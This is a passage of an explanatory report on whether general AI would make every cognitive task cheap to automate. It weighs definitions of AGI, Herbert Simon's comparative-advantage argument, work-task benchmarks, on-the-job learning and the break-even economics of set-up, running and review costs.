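# Whether general AI would make every cognitive task cheap to automate, and when it would be deployed

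## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that can do any cognitive task a person can do. Cognitive tasks, such as analysing data, writing and programming, consist of handling information, solving problems and making decisions, as opposed to physical work. Much of the debate about AGI concerns when it will exist. A separate question is how it would affect paid work. One argument about this has six steps, starting from the definition of AGI and ending with a claim about deployment, meaning putting the system to use.

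1. AGI can do any cognitive task that a person can do.
2. Developers can copy a trained system, so they pay the cost of making it only once.
3. Each further task therefore costs little beyond running the system.
4. Running the system costs less than paying a person a wage for the same work.
5. So any cognitive task becomes cheap to automate.
6. So the date of deployment is a choice about money and risk and no longer a question of ability.

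Steps 1, 2 and 4 are premises. Step 3 relies on 1 and 2, step 5 on 3 and 4, and step 6 on all the earlier steps. If the argument holds, an employer can assume that a machine could do its office work and only has to decide when to switch. The developer who owns the machine has to decide when to make it available to others.

### The terms, in one insurance office

A *task* is one unit of work with a recognisable result, such as deciding whether an insurance policy covers a particular burst pipe. A *job* is a changing set of tasks that one person carries out and coordinates. A claims handler's job, for example, also includes reading photographs, ringing the plumber, calming an angry customer and noticing fraud. Step 5 is about tasks rather than jobs. An insurer that can automate nine of a handler's ten tasks still needs somebody to do the tenth.

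*Compute* is computing capacity, meaning chips and the software and data centres around them. Developers need it for *training*, in which they adjust a model on an enormous number of examples until it performs well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The initial stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Running* the system, called inference, also takes compute, each time the insurer sends in a claim for a decision.

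Premise 2 rests on this contrast, since the system doesn't need to be trained again to handle the insurer's ten-thousandth claim. The contrast is less sharp than it used to be. According to Bengio and colleagues, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training (further training that refines a model for particular uses) and from extra compute at the time of use. "Reasoning" systems, for instance, work through intermediate steps before they answer, which improves the answers but makes each one more expensive.

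Three costs matter to the insurer. The *set-up cost* is the one-off cost of making the system able to do this task acceptably: connecting it to the policy files, perhaps training it further on old claims, and testing it on claims whose right answer the insurer already knows. The *running cost* is the cost of the compute for each claim, retries included. The *review cost* is the time a human handler spends checking and correcting the system's work for each acceptable decision. If S is the set-up cost, n the number of claims over which the insurer spreads it, r the running cost and v the review cost, then one acceptable decision costs on average

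c = S/n + r + v

and automation saves money when c is less than w, the cost of having a person do the task.

Some invented figures show how these costs add up. Suppose an insurer spends $200,000 setting up a system that handles 50,000 burst-pipe claims. Running it costs 50 cents a claim, and a handler paid $40 an hour spends six minutes checking each decision. Each claim then costs $4 for set-up, $0.50 for running and $4 for checking, or $8.50 in total. The same handler working alone would take 45 minutes, which costs $30. If the claims were of a rare kind and the insurer saw only 1,000 of them, set-up alone would cost $200 a claim. The handler would then be far cheaper, even though the system is just as able and costs no more to run.

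In these terms, step 3 is the claim that S/n and v are small for every task, and step 4 is the claim that r is below w. Copying a trained system does not by itself make S or v small, because the insurer must still give the copy access to its files and decide how far to trust it.

Step 6 treats two decisions as one, so this report uses a separate word for each. *Release* is the developer's decision to let others use a system, for example by selling insurers access to it. *Adoption* is the insurer's decision to use the system for burst-pipe claims. *Deployment* covers both, as well as a developer's own internal use, such as processing its staff's insurance claims with an unreleased system. The developer and the insurer have different things to gain and fear, so "the date of deployment" may refer to several dates.

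### Three definitions of AGI

Whether step 5 needs an argument depends on what "AGI" means in step 1, and usage varies considerably. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) grouped prominent definitions by what each counts as an achievement, then used them to assess the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on psychological test profiles, levels of capability, and how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was undecided under economic definitions because evidence that the systems were replacing labour was lacking. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement, but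 it shows that people can agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

For the six-step argument the difference that matters is how a definition treats cost.

The most common definitions of AGI mention only ability. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes this phrase and objects that it leaves out physical work such as moving around. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores systems from 0% to 100% with tests of the kind psychologists give to people.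 None of these definitions limits what a system may cost to use, so one that assessed insurance claims for burst pipes perfectly at $10,000 a claim could still qualify.

The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers, includes cost. An older survey had asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) set a more demanding condition, that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) kept that wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". "Every task" includes physical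 work, so HLMI is more demanding than the ability definitions in both scope and cost.

If step 1 uses HLMI as its definition of general AI, step 5 is true by definition. If machines can do every task more cheaply than people, they can do any cognitive task more cheaply, so steps 2, 3 and 4 are unnecessary. The argument is no easier to establish, though, because all the uncertainty about set-up, running and review costs is now part of the question of when HLMI will arrive, for which Grace and colleagues report even odds by 2047. Somebody who doubts that automation will be cheap has to predict a later date for HLMI. Step 6 is still a separate claim, because the survey wording covers feasibility but not adoption.

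The two meanings are easy to confuse. Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, reports that half of a group of forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and its definition includes "more cheaply". AI Futures Project, in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, reports a median of 2030 for what appears to be the same exercise, but expands the abbreviation as "human-level machine intelligence" and defines it as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This definition omits both cost and physical work. A reader who takes the date from a forecast about ability and the low cost from the survey definition has assumed step 5 without noticing.

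The economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of AGI does not require automation to be cheap. *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assigns each kind of work ω a number α(ω), the amount of compute a machine needs to produce one unit of it. If no machine can do the work, however much compute it uses, α(ω) is infinite. AGI has arrived when α(ω) is finite for every kind of work, including physical work, which also requires energy, and work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo imagines an artificial therapist that makes up for not being human by using a great deal of compute, and treats this as a case of very high α.

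Finite is a weak condition. If a unit of compute costs p, the running cost of the task is

r = α(ω) × p

Suppose an hour on a chip costs $3. A burst-pipe claim that takes ten minutes of chip time, as in the example above, costs 50 cents to run. A claim that took 100 chip-hours would cost $300, ten times the handler's $30. The insurer should automate the first claim and keep the handler for the second, but both are compatible with AGI in Restrepo's sense because α is finite in each case. Restrepo says explicitly that AGI makes it feasible, but not necessarily sensible, to do all work with compute, and then models which work machines take over as compute grows.

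For cognitive tasks, Restrepo's definition is nearly equivalent to the ability definitions, since a system that can do a task at all does it with some finite amount of compute. Restrepo's definition also includes a term for that amount. Under either kind of definition, step 5 needs a separate argument about the cost of each task. From here on, this report uses "AGI" as a claim about ability that leaves the costs to be settled.

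### Herbert Simon's version of 1960

The distinction between what machines can do and what is profitable to have them do is older than the term AGI. In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote the essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" for a volume marking the tenth anniversary of Carnegie Tech's business school. He reprinted it in *The Shape of Automation* (1965). Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) quotes the essay at length and calls it somewhat neglected.

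In it, Simon forecast that in much less than twenty-five years there would be the technical capability of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". He also claimed that this capability "says nothing of how we shall use them". Their use would be determined by comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do the work for which it gives up the least other output, even if one of them is better at everything. Langlois illustrates this with two people in an office, one of whom is better at both management and secretarial work, but by a wider margin at management. It can still make sense to give the other all the secretarial work, because the better manager would have less time to manage if they also did the typing.

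Simon applied the same reasoning to machines. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, firms should employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. If computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, at equal quality, firms will use computers for the investment decisions and executives for the grievances.

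The bookkeeping example depends on the price of computer time. Suppose bookkeepers and stenographers both earn a made-up wage of $2 an hour. By Simon's ratios, an hour of computer time then replaces $2,000 worth of bookkeeping or $200 worth of dictation. If that hour costs $500, the firm automates the bookkeeping and keeps its stenographers. If it costs $100, the firm saves money by automating both. So comparative advantage keeps a person at a task that a machine does better only while machine time is so scarce, and therefore so expensive, that it is worth saving for other tasks.

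The principle also supports weaker conclusions about wages than about employment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, which draws on Simon's 1965 text, presents it as the standard answer to fears that machines will replace people, since both can be fully employed whatever their relative productivity. Even if that is true, a person can be fully employed at a very low wage. Simon emphasized institutions as well as the principle. In a May 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he pointed to American unemployment below 4 per cent after half a century of rapid technical change, and concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment.

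Simon's forecast about technical capability corresponds to step 1 but adds a date, which was wrong. As Langlois recalls, Simon also expected machines to duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade, but this did not happen in the 1970s. His claim about use anticipates step 6, that economics decides once ability is no longer in question. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) similarly says in its abstract that as the programming problems are solved, the choice between man and computer depends less on feasibility and more on economic and other consequences. But Simon reached step 6 without step 5, and the stenographer case is a counterexample to step 5, because the machine can take dictation a hundred times faster than a person and may still be too expensive to use.

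Simon thought that people would keep their greatest advantage in flexible, general-purpose thinking, sensing and moving. AGI would by definition match people at the thinking, which weakens his guess about which work stays with them. The principle of comparative advantage still holds as long as the machine's lead is larger in some tasks than in others.

Langlois went further than Simon and argued that general machines would be a poor investment anyway. Engineers nearly always find it cheaper to simplify the surroundings than to build a machine that can handle complicated ones. For example, railway companies laid track across the American continent instead of designing a locomotive that could climb. On this view, machines remain "idiots-savants" for economic reasons, whatever AI research achieves, and mechanising a task pays only when there is enough of it to do. Premise 2 is the natural reply.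 If a developer pays for flexibility once, in training, and then copies it into every office, flexibility is no longer the expensive option. The strength of this reply depends on whether one general system can take on every task as it stands or needs costly new work for each.

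## Whether general intelligence implies the ability to do every task

Step 1 is true by the definition of AGI. But developers build systems with particular strengths, and at some point most people will probably start calling one of them generally intelligent. It is an empirical question whether that system could take over every cognitive task or would have gaps that leave work for people.

### The case from shared abilities

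The main reason to expect general AI to have few gaps in its abilities is that people have few. Humans did not evolve to assess insurance claims or write software, but an ordinary adult can learn to do either, and most other jobs. This suggests that a few underlying abilities, such as learning what other people already know, account for most of what any job requires. If almost every task also needs those abilities at close to the human level to produce a useful result, a system somewhat below that level would fail at nearly everything. A system that reached it would become useful at a great many tasks at about the same time.

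The argument can be written as a condition. Let a(i) be the system's level at ability i, and t(i, j) the level of that ability that task j requires. The system can do task j only if

a(i) ≥ t(i, j) for every ability i

The argument then claims that there are few abilities and that the required levels lie close together near the human level. If both claims are true, the number of tasks the system can do stays low for years and then jumps. Anyone tracking progress by counting the tasks at which machines beat people would get little warning of the jump.

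Some people extend this to the years before AGI. They think getting a narrow system to do one task well enough is often not worth the trouble, so AI will change fairly little until AGI arrives and then change nearly everything. One reply is that this is mostly right, but that weaker systems will do a fair number of tasks along the way, without causing widespread unemployment until very late. A second reply is that people working with AI tools can do much better than either could alone. Improving many tasks by 10 or 20 per cent would change the economy a lot, even if users thought of it as better software. A third is that narrow systems may become easy to reuse. Setting up an online shop was a big project in the late 1990s and now takes hours. Developers might likewise assemble a system for a new task from ready-made parts for perception, planning and prediction.

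So far, programming fits the second reply best. By early 2026, coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) had changed how programmers worked, well before anyone could hand the whole job over to them.

### Uneven abilities

The condition above has to hold for every ability, so it matters whether "human-level" describes all of them or only their average. Suppose a person scores 100 on each of three abilities, and a system scores 150 at reasoning about text, 120 at memory and 80 at reading pictures. The system's average is about 117, but it still can't do any task that requires a human level of skill at reading pictures, such as judging photographs of a burst pipe for an insurer.

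A defender of the shared-abilities argument can reply that the gap will close and the jump will come when it does, which may well be right. But the date of the jump then depends on the system's weakest ability, and by that time the system will be far better than people at the others. Until then, the order in which machines master tasks may have little to do with how hard people find them.

AI researchers have had trouble predicting the order in which AI will become able to do different tasks. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only one of the 39 tasks had a later expected date than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI): solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. In November 2026, a computer-checked proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, appeared that had been made with AI. That same month, several leading models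 still failed to count how many coffee mugs in a picture had no steam rising from them.

The mugs come from a test that researchers at Google designed to find such failures (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). The researchers wrote 544 questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family share the same logic but differ in details such as names or layout. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three of four people got it right. Eighteen models then answered every question six times, without tools.

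The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Small differences in single-try accuracy became large differences on the stricter measure. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first and 29.4 points behind on the second.

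Some decline is a matter of arithmetic. If a model is right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets 16 answers in a row right with probability

p × p × ... × p = p^16

Gemini 4 Carbon's single-try accuracy of 95.6% would give a score of 49% if its errors fell at random, but it scored 80.5% because they cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. An employer can use testing to find the questions a system always gets wrong and give those to a person, but intermittent errors may not show up until the system is in use. Asking a second model may not help much either, since in one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

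Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning did little to reduce them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. People, by contrast, were most accurate on the vision questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64).

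This is good evidence that abilities are uneven, but weaker evidence that machines are less dependable than the people they might replace. The researchers chose questions that had tripped up models, so the scores don't estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use. They also never gave people the strict test. Individual people, working with pen and paper, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the single-try accuracy of each of the top twelve models on the full set. If human errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. That figure is a rough guide, because the errors probably aren't independent and an employee who knew that mistakes mattered would check their work. But an insurer would be comparing the system with its present claims handlers, who also make mistakes.

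Consistency still matters a lot for substitution. If a claim file contains ten photographs and the system has a 97% chance of reading each one correctly, it has about a 74% chance of reading the whole file correctly, again assuming independent errors. Single-try accuracy of 97% therefore doesn't mean that the insurer can hand 97% of its files to the system.

### Tests with whole pieces of work

Short questions are a limited measure of work, and two other tests use longer assignments. OpenAI developed one of them, GDPval, which *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares with similar tests. OpenAI picked 44 occupations with a lot of digital work from the nine industries that contribute most to US output, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. One task is to prepare a price quote for a medical equipment maker, and another is to compile a report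 on an insurance claim from the notes of two field investigators. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI system's output with a professional's and pick the better one or declare a tie.

By February 2026 the top system, GPT-5.2 Pro, won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%. Later models may do better, but there is less data on them from human judges. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ran GPT-6 Astra on GDPval tasks in September and found that it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for two of Anthropic's models. The number of turns measures how much back-and-forth the system needs, not whether a client would accept the result.

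OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, omits GDPval from its results table but includes several other tests of professional work. Astra scored 95.9% on a test of computer-aided design, 41.4% on AutomationBench and 40.9% on OpenAI's own data science tasks. The tests differ in difficulty, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable, and the gains over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, are perhaps more informative. The result for reading string quartet sheet music rose from 0.19 to 0.84 out of 1, while the result for OpenAI's internal design tasks rose from 47.4% to 50.0%. If a few shared abilities determined performance on all these tasks, the gains would probably be more alike.

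The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 of these projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. Scale AI gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200 per project, while Brand and Burnham report an average of 29 hours, which is higher because a few projects took very long. The AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

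When the test came out in 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Some of the increase may be due to extra time and better tools. The first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, whereas the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI system that criticised drafts. These changes are unlikely to explain most of the increase, since Brand and Burnham report that an earlier Claude model scored only 4% after similar improvements. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the 15.8% figure is probably out of date.

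The difference between 74% and 15.8% probably has more to do with the kind of work than with the length of the projects. The Center for AI Safety found that, within the Remote Labor Index, systems did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at some things a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. Projects in the index had to have results that people could judge by looking or listening, so it is full of multimedia work, in which current systems are weak.

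One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator and a malformed 3D model that did not match it. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing human judges with an AI judge, it ranked the models in roughly the right order but accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. The Center attributes this gap to the AI judge lacking the computer skills needed to evaluate such work, which are the same skills that AI systems lack when doing it.

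A sixfold rise in less than a year, over such varied work, could be the start of a jump, or systems could be getting good at a few kinds of project while the others stay out of reach. An overall percentage can't distinguish between these possibilities, so a breakdown by field for each new model would be more informative.

Even a perfect score on either test would leave much of a professional's work untested. Brand and Burnham point out that the system gets one complete set of instructions and hands in one result. It does not have to find out what the client really wants, search through years of messy files or know the company's policies. They expect professionals to spend more time delegating and checking if systems score highly, but they do not take high scores as a sign that whole jobs can be automated.

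### What people learn on the job

A new claims handler may be nearly useless in the first week and valuable after a year, without becoming more intelligent. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, thinks AI systems lack this ability to learn on the job. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked. A model could pick up his preferences during a session, but lost them when it ended.

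Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, sending them away at the first mistake, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong, which would never be good enough. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even though AI systems could do many of the separate tasks.

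His second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives the example of a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the same dinner replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that a system could easily be trained to do it. Patel thought this missed the point. Laboratories prepare their slides differently, so somebody would have to retrain the system for each laboratory, and train it for every other small task in the biologist's day. That is expensive, and a person doesn't need to be retrained in this way. He also rejects the idea that employers are merely slow to adopt systems that could already do the work.

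One answer to Patel is to retrain a general model in layers. A legal AI company could specialise it first in law, then in one country's law, then in a large firm's practices and finally in a department's. Retraining a model for a single podcast would rarely be worth the cost, but automation can transform an economy without reaching every niche, and cheap general-purpose editing might be good enough for most podcasters.

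Another answer is to put the context where the model can consult it. Patel complained that when a coding system compressed a long session into a summary, it would sometimes undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. OpenAI has since addressed this fault by letting GPT-6 Astra, in its coding product, keep notes throughout a long job and search earlier parts of the session, including details it didn't write down. The model also scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving items from very long texts, up from its predecessor's 73.8%. This is a real improvement on what Patel described, but a model that can remember why an editor rejected a clip hasn't necessarily developed an editor's judgement.

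Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that people and machines differ only in degree. He argued that people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts in response to rewards, could work in much the same way. He thought current systems were worse at judging their own work and needed many more examples to learn, but were improving at both. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most useful work at the time, because the systems of mid-2025 often failed at programming when they were confused or bad at carrying out long tasks.

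A comment on the December essay suggests that many copies of a system, learning together, might pick up a new job faster than a person would. Even if the system needs a thousand times as many examples as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect them and share what they learn. The comment concedes that this can't work for something like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Collective learning would work well for an insurer's burst-pipe claims, but not for a kind of dispute that comes up once in ten years.

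Patel objects mainly to calling existing systems general, and he doesn't deny that AGI could do every job. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, and he expects the effect to be enormous. If learning from experience is one of the few shared abilities, his view is close to the case for a sudden jump, with learning as the last ability to arrive. He and his critics would then disagree about timing and about how far retraining and notes can make up for not learning from experience. His view also means that "can do any task" in step 1 has to include tasks that the system could do only after some time on the job.

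### Work that people may want a human to do

Some other tasks might still need a human, however capable machines became. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, yet people still play each other and watch the best human players, because they care who is playing as well as how good the moves are. Some customers want a suit that a tailor made by hand. A dying person may want company from somebody who can feel sorrow, not just recognise it and respond suitably. Many people also think, on moral grounds, that a human should decide a prison sentence or whether to fire a weapon, for instance because only a human can bear responsibility for the decision.

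Whether these cases contradict step 1 depends on how one describes the task. A sufficiently able machine can reach a correct and well-reasoned sentence, but no machine, however intelligent, can do the task if it is described as one citizen judging another. The definition of HLMI excludes these cases, so a forecast of HLMI doesn't cover them.

Restrepo's example of an artificial therapist suggests a different answer, that extra compute can make up for the missing human touch. This is convincing where people mainly want the result. Many taxpayers who once met with an accountant now use software, and few seem to miss the conversation. It is much less convincing for chess, because no amount of compute can make a computer's game a human one.

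Preferences can change, however. Someone who insists on a human doctor today may feel differently if machines become much better at diagnosis, and people may come to admire some art because a machine made it. Moral objections are more durable if they don't depend on results. If machines came to explain their decisions better than human judges do, people who want human judges for their explanations would have to reconsider, but people who think judgement by a machine is wrong in itself would not.

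It is hard to say how much paid work this protects. In the insurance office it would probably be a small part of the job. A customer whose kitchen has flooded may insist on talking to a person, but is unlikely to care who worked out whether the policy covers the pipe.

### Why forecasts for tasks and jobs differ by 69 years

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some of their 2,778 respondents when HLMI would arrive. They asked others about "full automation of labor", which replaces "every task" in the HLMI definition with every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, but of full automation only by 2116. This is puzzling because occupations consist of tasks, so it seems that machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, or very nearly. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues say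 they don't know what causes it.

Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the other question might have allowed for wars or other disasters. But to add 69 years, they would have had to think of such disasters unprompted and consider them very likely, which seems doubtful.

Some respondents may instead have estimated when automation would be adopted. The instructions ruled this out, but "full automation of labor" does sound like an economy in which machines already do the work. Oddly, this reading implies that employers would keep paying people for decades to do jobs that machines could do better and more cheaply. Others may have given later dates because they were reluctant to accept what the question implied. Full automation covers every occupation, including chief executives and ministers, so it means that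 machines could run companies and governments.

The forecasts are also less certain than single dates suggest. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50% chance, the answer was 17 years away. When they asked for the probability of HLMI in fixed years, the answers implied 34 years. The form of the question can therefore double the wait, although that 17-year difference is still far smaller than the 69-year gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation. The date for full automation is the less certain of the two. The survey a year earlier had put it at 2164, and respondents who received fixed years usually gave probabilities for at most 50 years ahead, so a date in the next century depends heavily on the curve fitted to their answers.

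The explanation that fits best, in my absence of any direct test, is that the two groups had different things in mind.

Before the general question, people in the HLMI group often saw a few specific tasks, such as folding laundry or assembling Lego from instructions. The other group saw four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and had to name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. The first group may therefore have read "every task" as a long list of well-specified pieces of work, while the second may have read "every occupation" as including everything that surgeons and researchers do without instructions. Some respondents may also have thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical.

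The survey data would allow a partial check, because respondents saw different, randomly assigned sets of specific tasks. If those who saw easier tasks gave earlier dates for HLMI, the examples affected what they took "every task" to mean. If so, 2047 is a forecast for work that somebody has already divided up and described. A claims handler's job also includes noticing that a file needs a phone call nobody has asked for, and the later date may better indicate when respondents expected machines to do that.

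## What it costs to make a system able to do one more task

Even when a system has all the abilities a task requires, somebody has to pay to set it up for that task. This set-up cost could be a few hundred dollars or a few million. Step 3 of the argument, that each further task costs little beyond running the system, holds for rare tasks only if the set-up cost is near the low end.

### The break-even rule

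Leave aside the review cost for now. Automation then saves money when the set-up cost S, spread over n uses, plus the running cost r is less than the human cost w:

S/n + r < w

The system therefore pays for itself after

n* = S / (w − r)

uses, provided that r is less than w. If r is more than w, no number of uses is enough.

Suppose a system costs $1 million to set up and does for $0.50 what a person does for $10. It saves $9.50 per use, so it breaks even after about 105,000 uses. A large insurer may handle that many claims for burst pipes, but it won't handle that many disputes over thatched roofs. Now suppose a general system needs only instructions. If a supervisor who earns $50 an hour spends ten hours writing them and testing them on past cases, the set-up cost is $500, and the system breaks even after about 53 uses.

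Offices have many tasks that come up a few hundred times a year. With the same wage and running cost, none of these tasks is worth automating if it costs $1 million to make a system able to do each one, but most are if it costs $500. The claim that generality makes rare tasks cheap to automate rests mainly on this difference in upfront cost.

The rule depends on what n includes. If the insurer's rules change every January and the supervisor has to start again, n covers only one year of claims. If a software company pays for the set-up and sells the result to a hundred insurers, n covers all their claims, though each insurer may still have set-up costs of its own.

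### Custom vision systems, as of 2024

A 2024 study gives an idea of how much work a high set-up cost can keep from being automated. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues asked which tasks US businesses would save money by automating with computer vision, software that interprets images. They searched a US government catalogue of almost 20,000 work tasks and picked out 420 that consist of looking at something and judging it, such as checking whether a tray holds the right items. In a survey, they asked people who knew these tasks how accurate a worker has to be. Then they estimated the cost of building a system with that accuracy and using it for five years, and compared it with what firms pay people for the same work.

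Set-up and maintenance made up almost all of the cost. Svanberg and colleagues assumed $1,765,000 for a six-month engineering project and $242,840 a year for maintenance, plus the cost of training data. A chip to run the system cost 34 cents an hour. The data could be very expensive where mistakes mattered, because halving the error rate in their formula takes about 320 times as many examples.

One example is a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 and spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have gone bad. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year. Even a "bare-bones" system, with free data and computing and a small team doing the engineering for $165,000, would cost $122,840 a year to maintain. Counting only wages and without discounting, a bakery would need about 55 bakers to break even on that system, or more than 200 with the full engineering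 costs.

Most firms are in the bakery's position. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming, and automation would have saved firms money on tasks making up only 23% of that pay. The share rose to 49% in the bare-bones version, and to 88% if a single system could do each task for every firm in the country. The 88% figure assumes no improvement in the technology, only that n includes the whole economy.

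Some of the inputs are weak. Svanberg and colleagues took their engineering costs from a case study of one project, which involved predicting time series rather than vision, and applied them to every task. About 40% of the tasks required more accuracy than any system in the data behind their cost formula had reached, so they had to extrapolate. They varied these assumptions one at a time, including an 80% cut in engineering costs, and the 23% estimate never rose above 33%. These checks are reassuring about the main result for custom systems, but they don't cover a system that needs no custom engineering.

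Such systems are the main thing that has changed since the study. Svanberg and colleagues assumed that a firm would start from an image model with 144 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and train it further on its own pictures. A firm can now send a photograph to a general model with written instructions. Svanberg and colleagues considered this possibility and expected general models to lower costs, but thought they were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely, partly because much of the necessary data is private. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no outside developer would have had pictures of all those parts. A model that can look things up in the manufacturer's catalogue might not need to have seen them in training. But Kelly and colleagues found that the leading models still make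 most of their mistakes in visual perception, so vision may be one of the last areas in which instructions are enough.

The study's 23% is therefore best read as a figure for custom systems at about 2022 prices. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, kept the custom training but let firms choose how accurate a system to buy. It found that a firm acting alone would automate work worth about 11% of the pay for vision tasks, mostly by letting a system do part of a task and leaving the rest to people. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the 23%, because the earlier study only let firms automate a task completely or not at all. Partial automation is often cheapest because the last few points of accuracy cost so much. An insurer might pay for a system that reads the clear photographs and have a handler look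 at the blurred ones. Li and colleagues find that when many firms share one system, making it more accurate is worth the cost and leaves people only a small part of the work.

Both studies imply that the share of work worth automating rises slowly as costs fall. In the 2024 study, set-up costs had to fall by a constant factor for each further share of work. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article by some of the same researchers, therefore predicts two phases of automation: a disruptive one for tasks already worth automating, and a slower one for tasks that need large cost reductions or new business models. If general systems within a few years cut costs from $1 million to $500, a factor of 2,000, much of the slower phase would be over quickly. People would still do some work, because even a $1,000 system would not pay for itself in some small firms where low-paid workers spend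 little time on the task.

### Training that many tasks share

Each custom vision system has to recover its own set-up cost, whereas a general system's training cost is spread across all its tasks. If a training run costs $500 million and people use the resulting system ten billion times, training adds five cents to each use. In models of this kind, the key variable for each task is how large the training run has to be before the system can do it.

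Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used this approach to estimate how quickly AI would go from being able to readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the changes needed and could make them within a year if they gave this priority. Because this definition already includes the cost of fitting a system to a task, the order in which tasks become readily automatable depends only on training.

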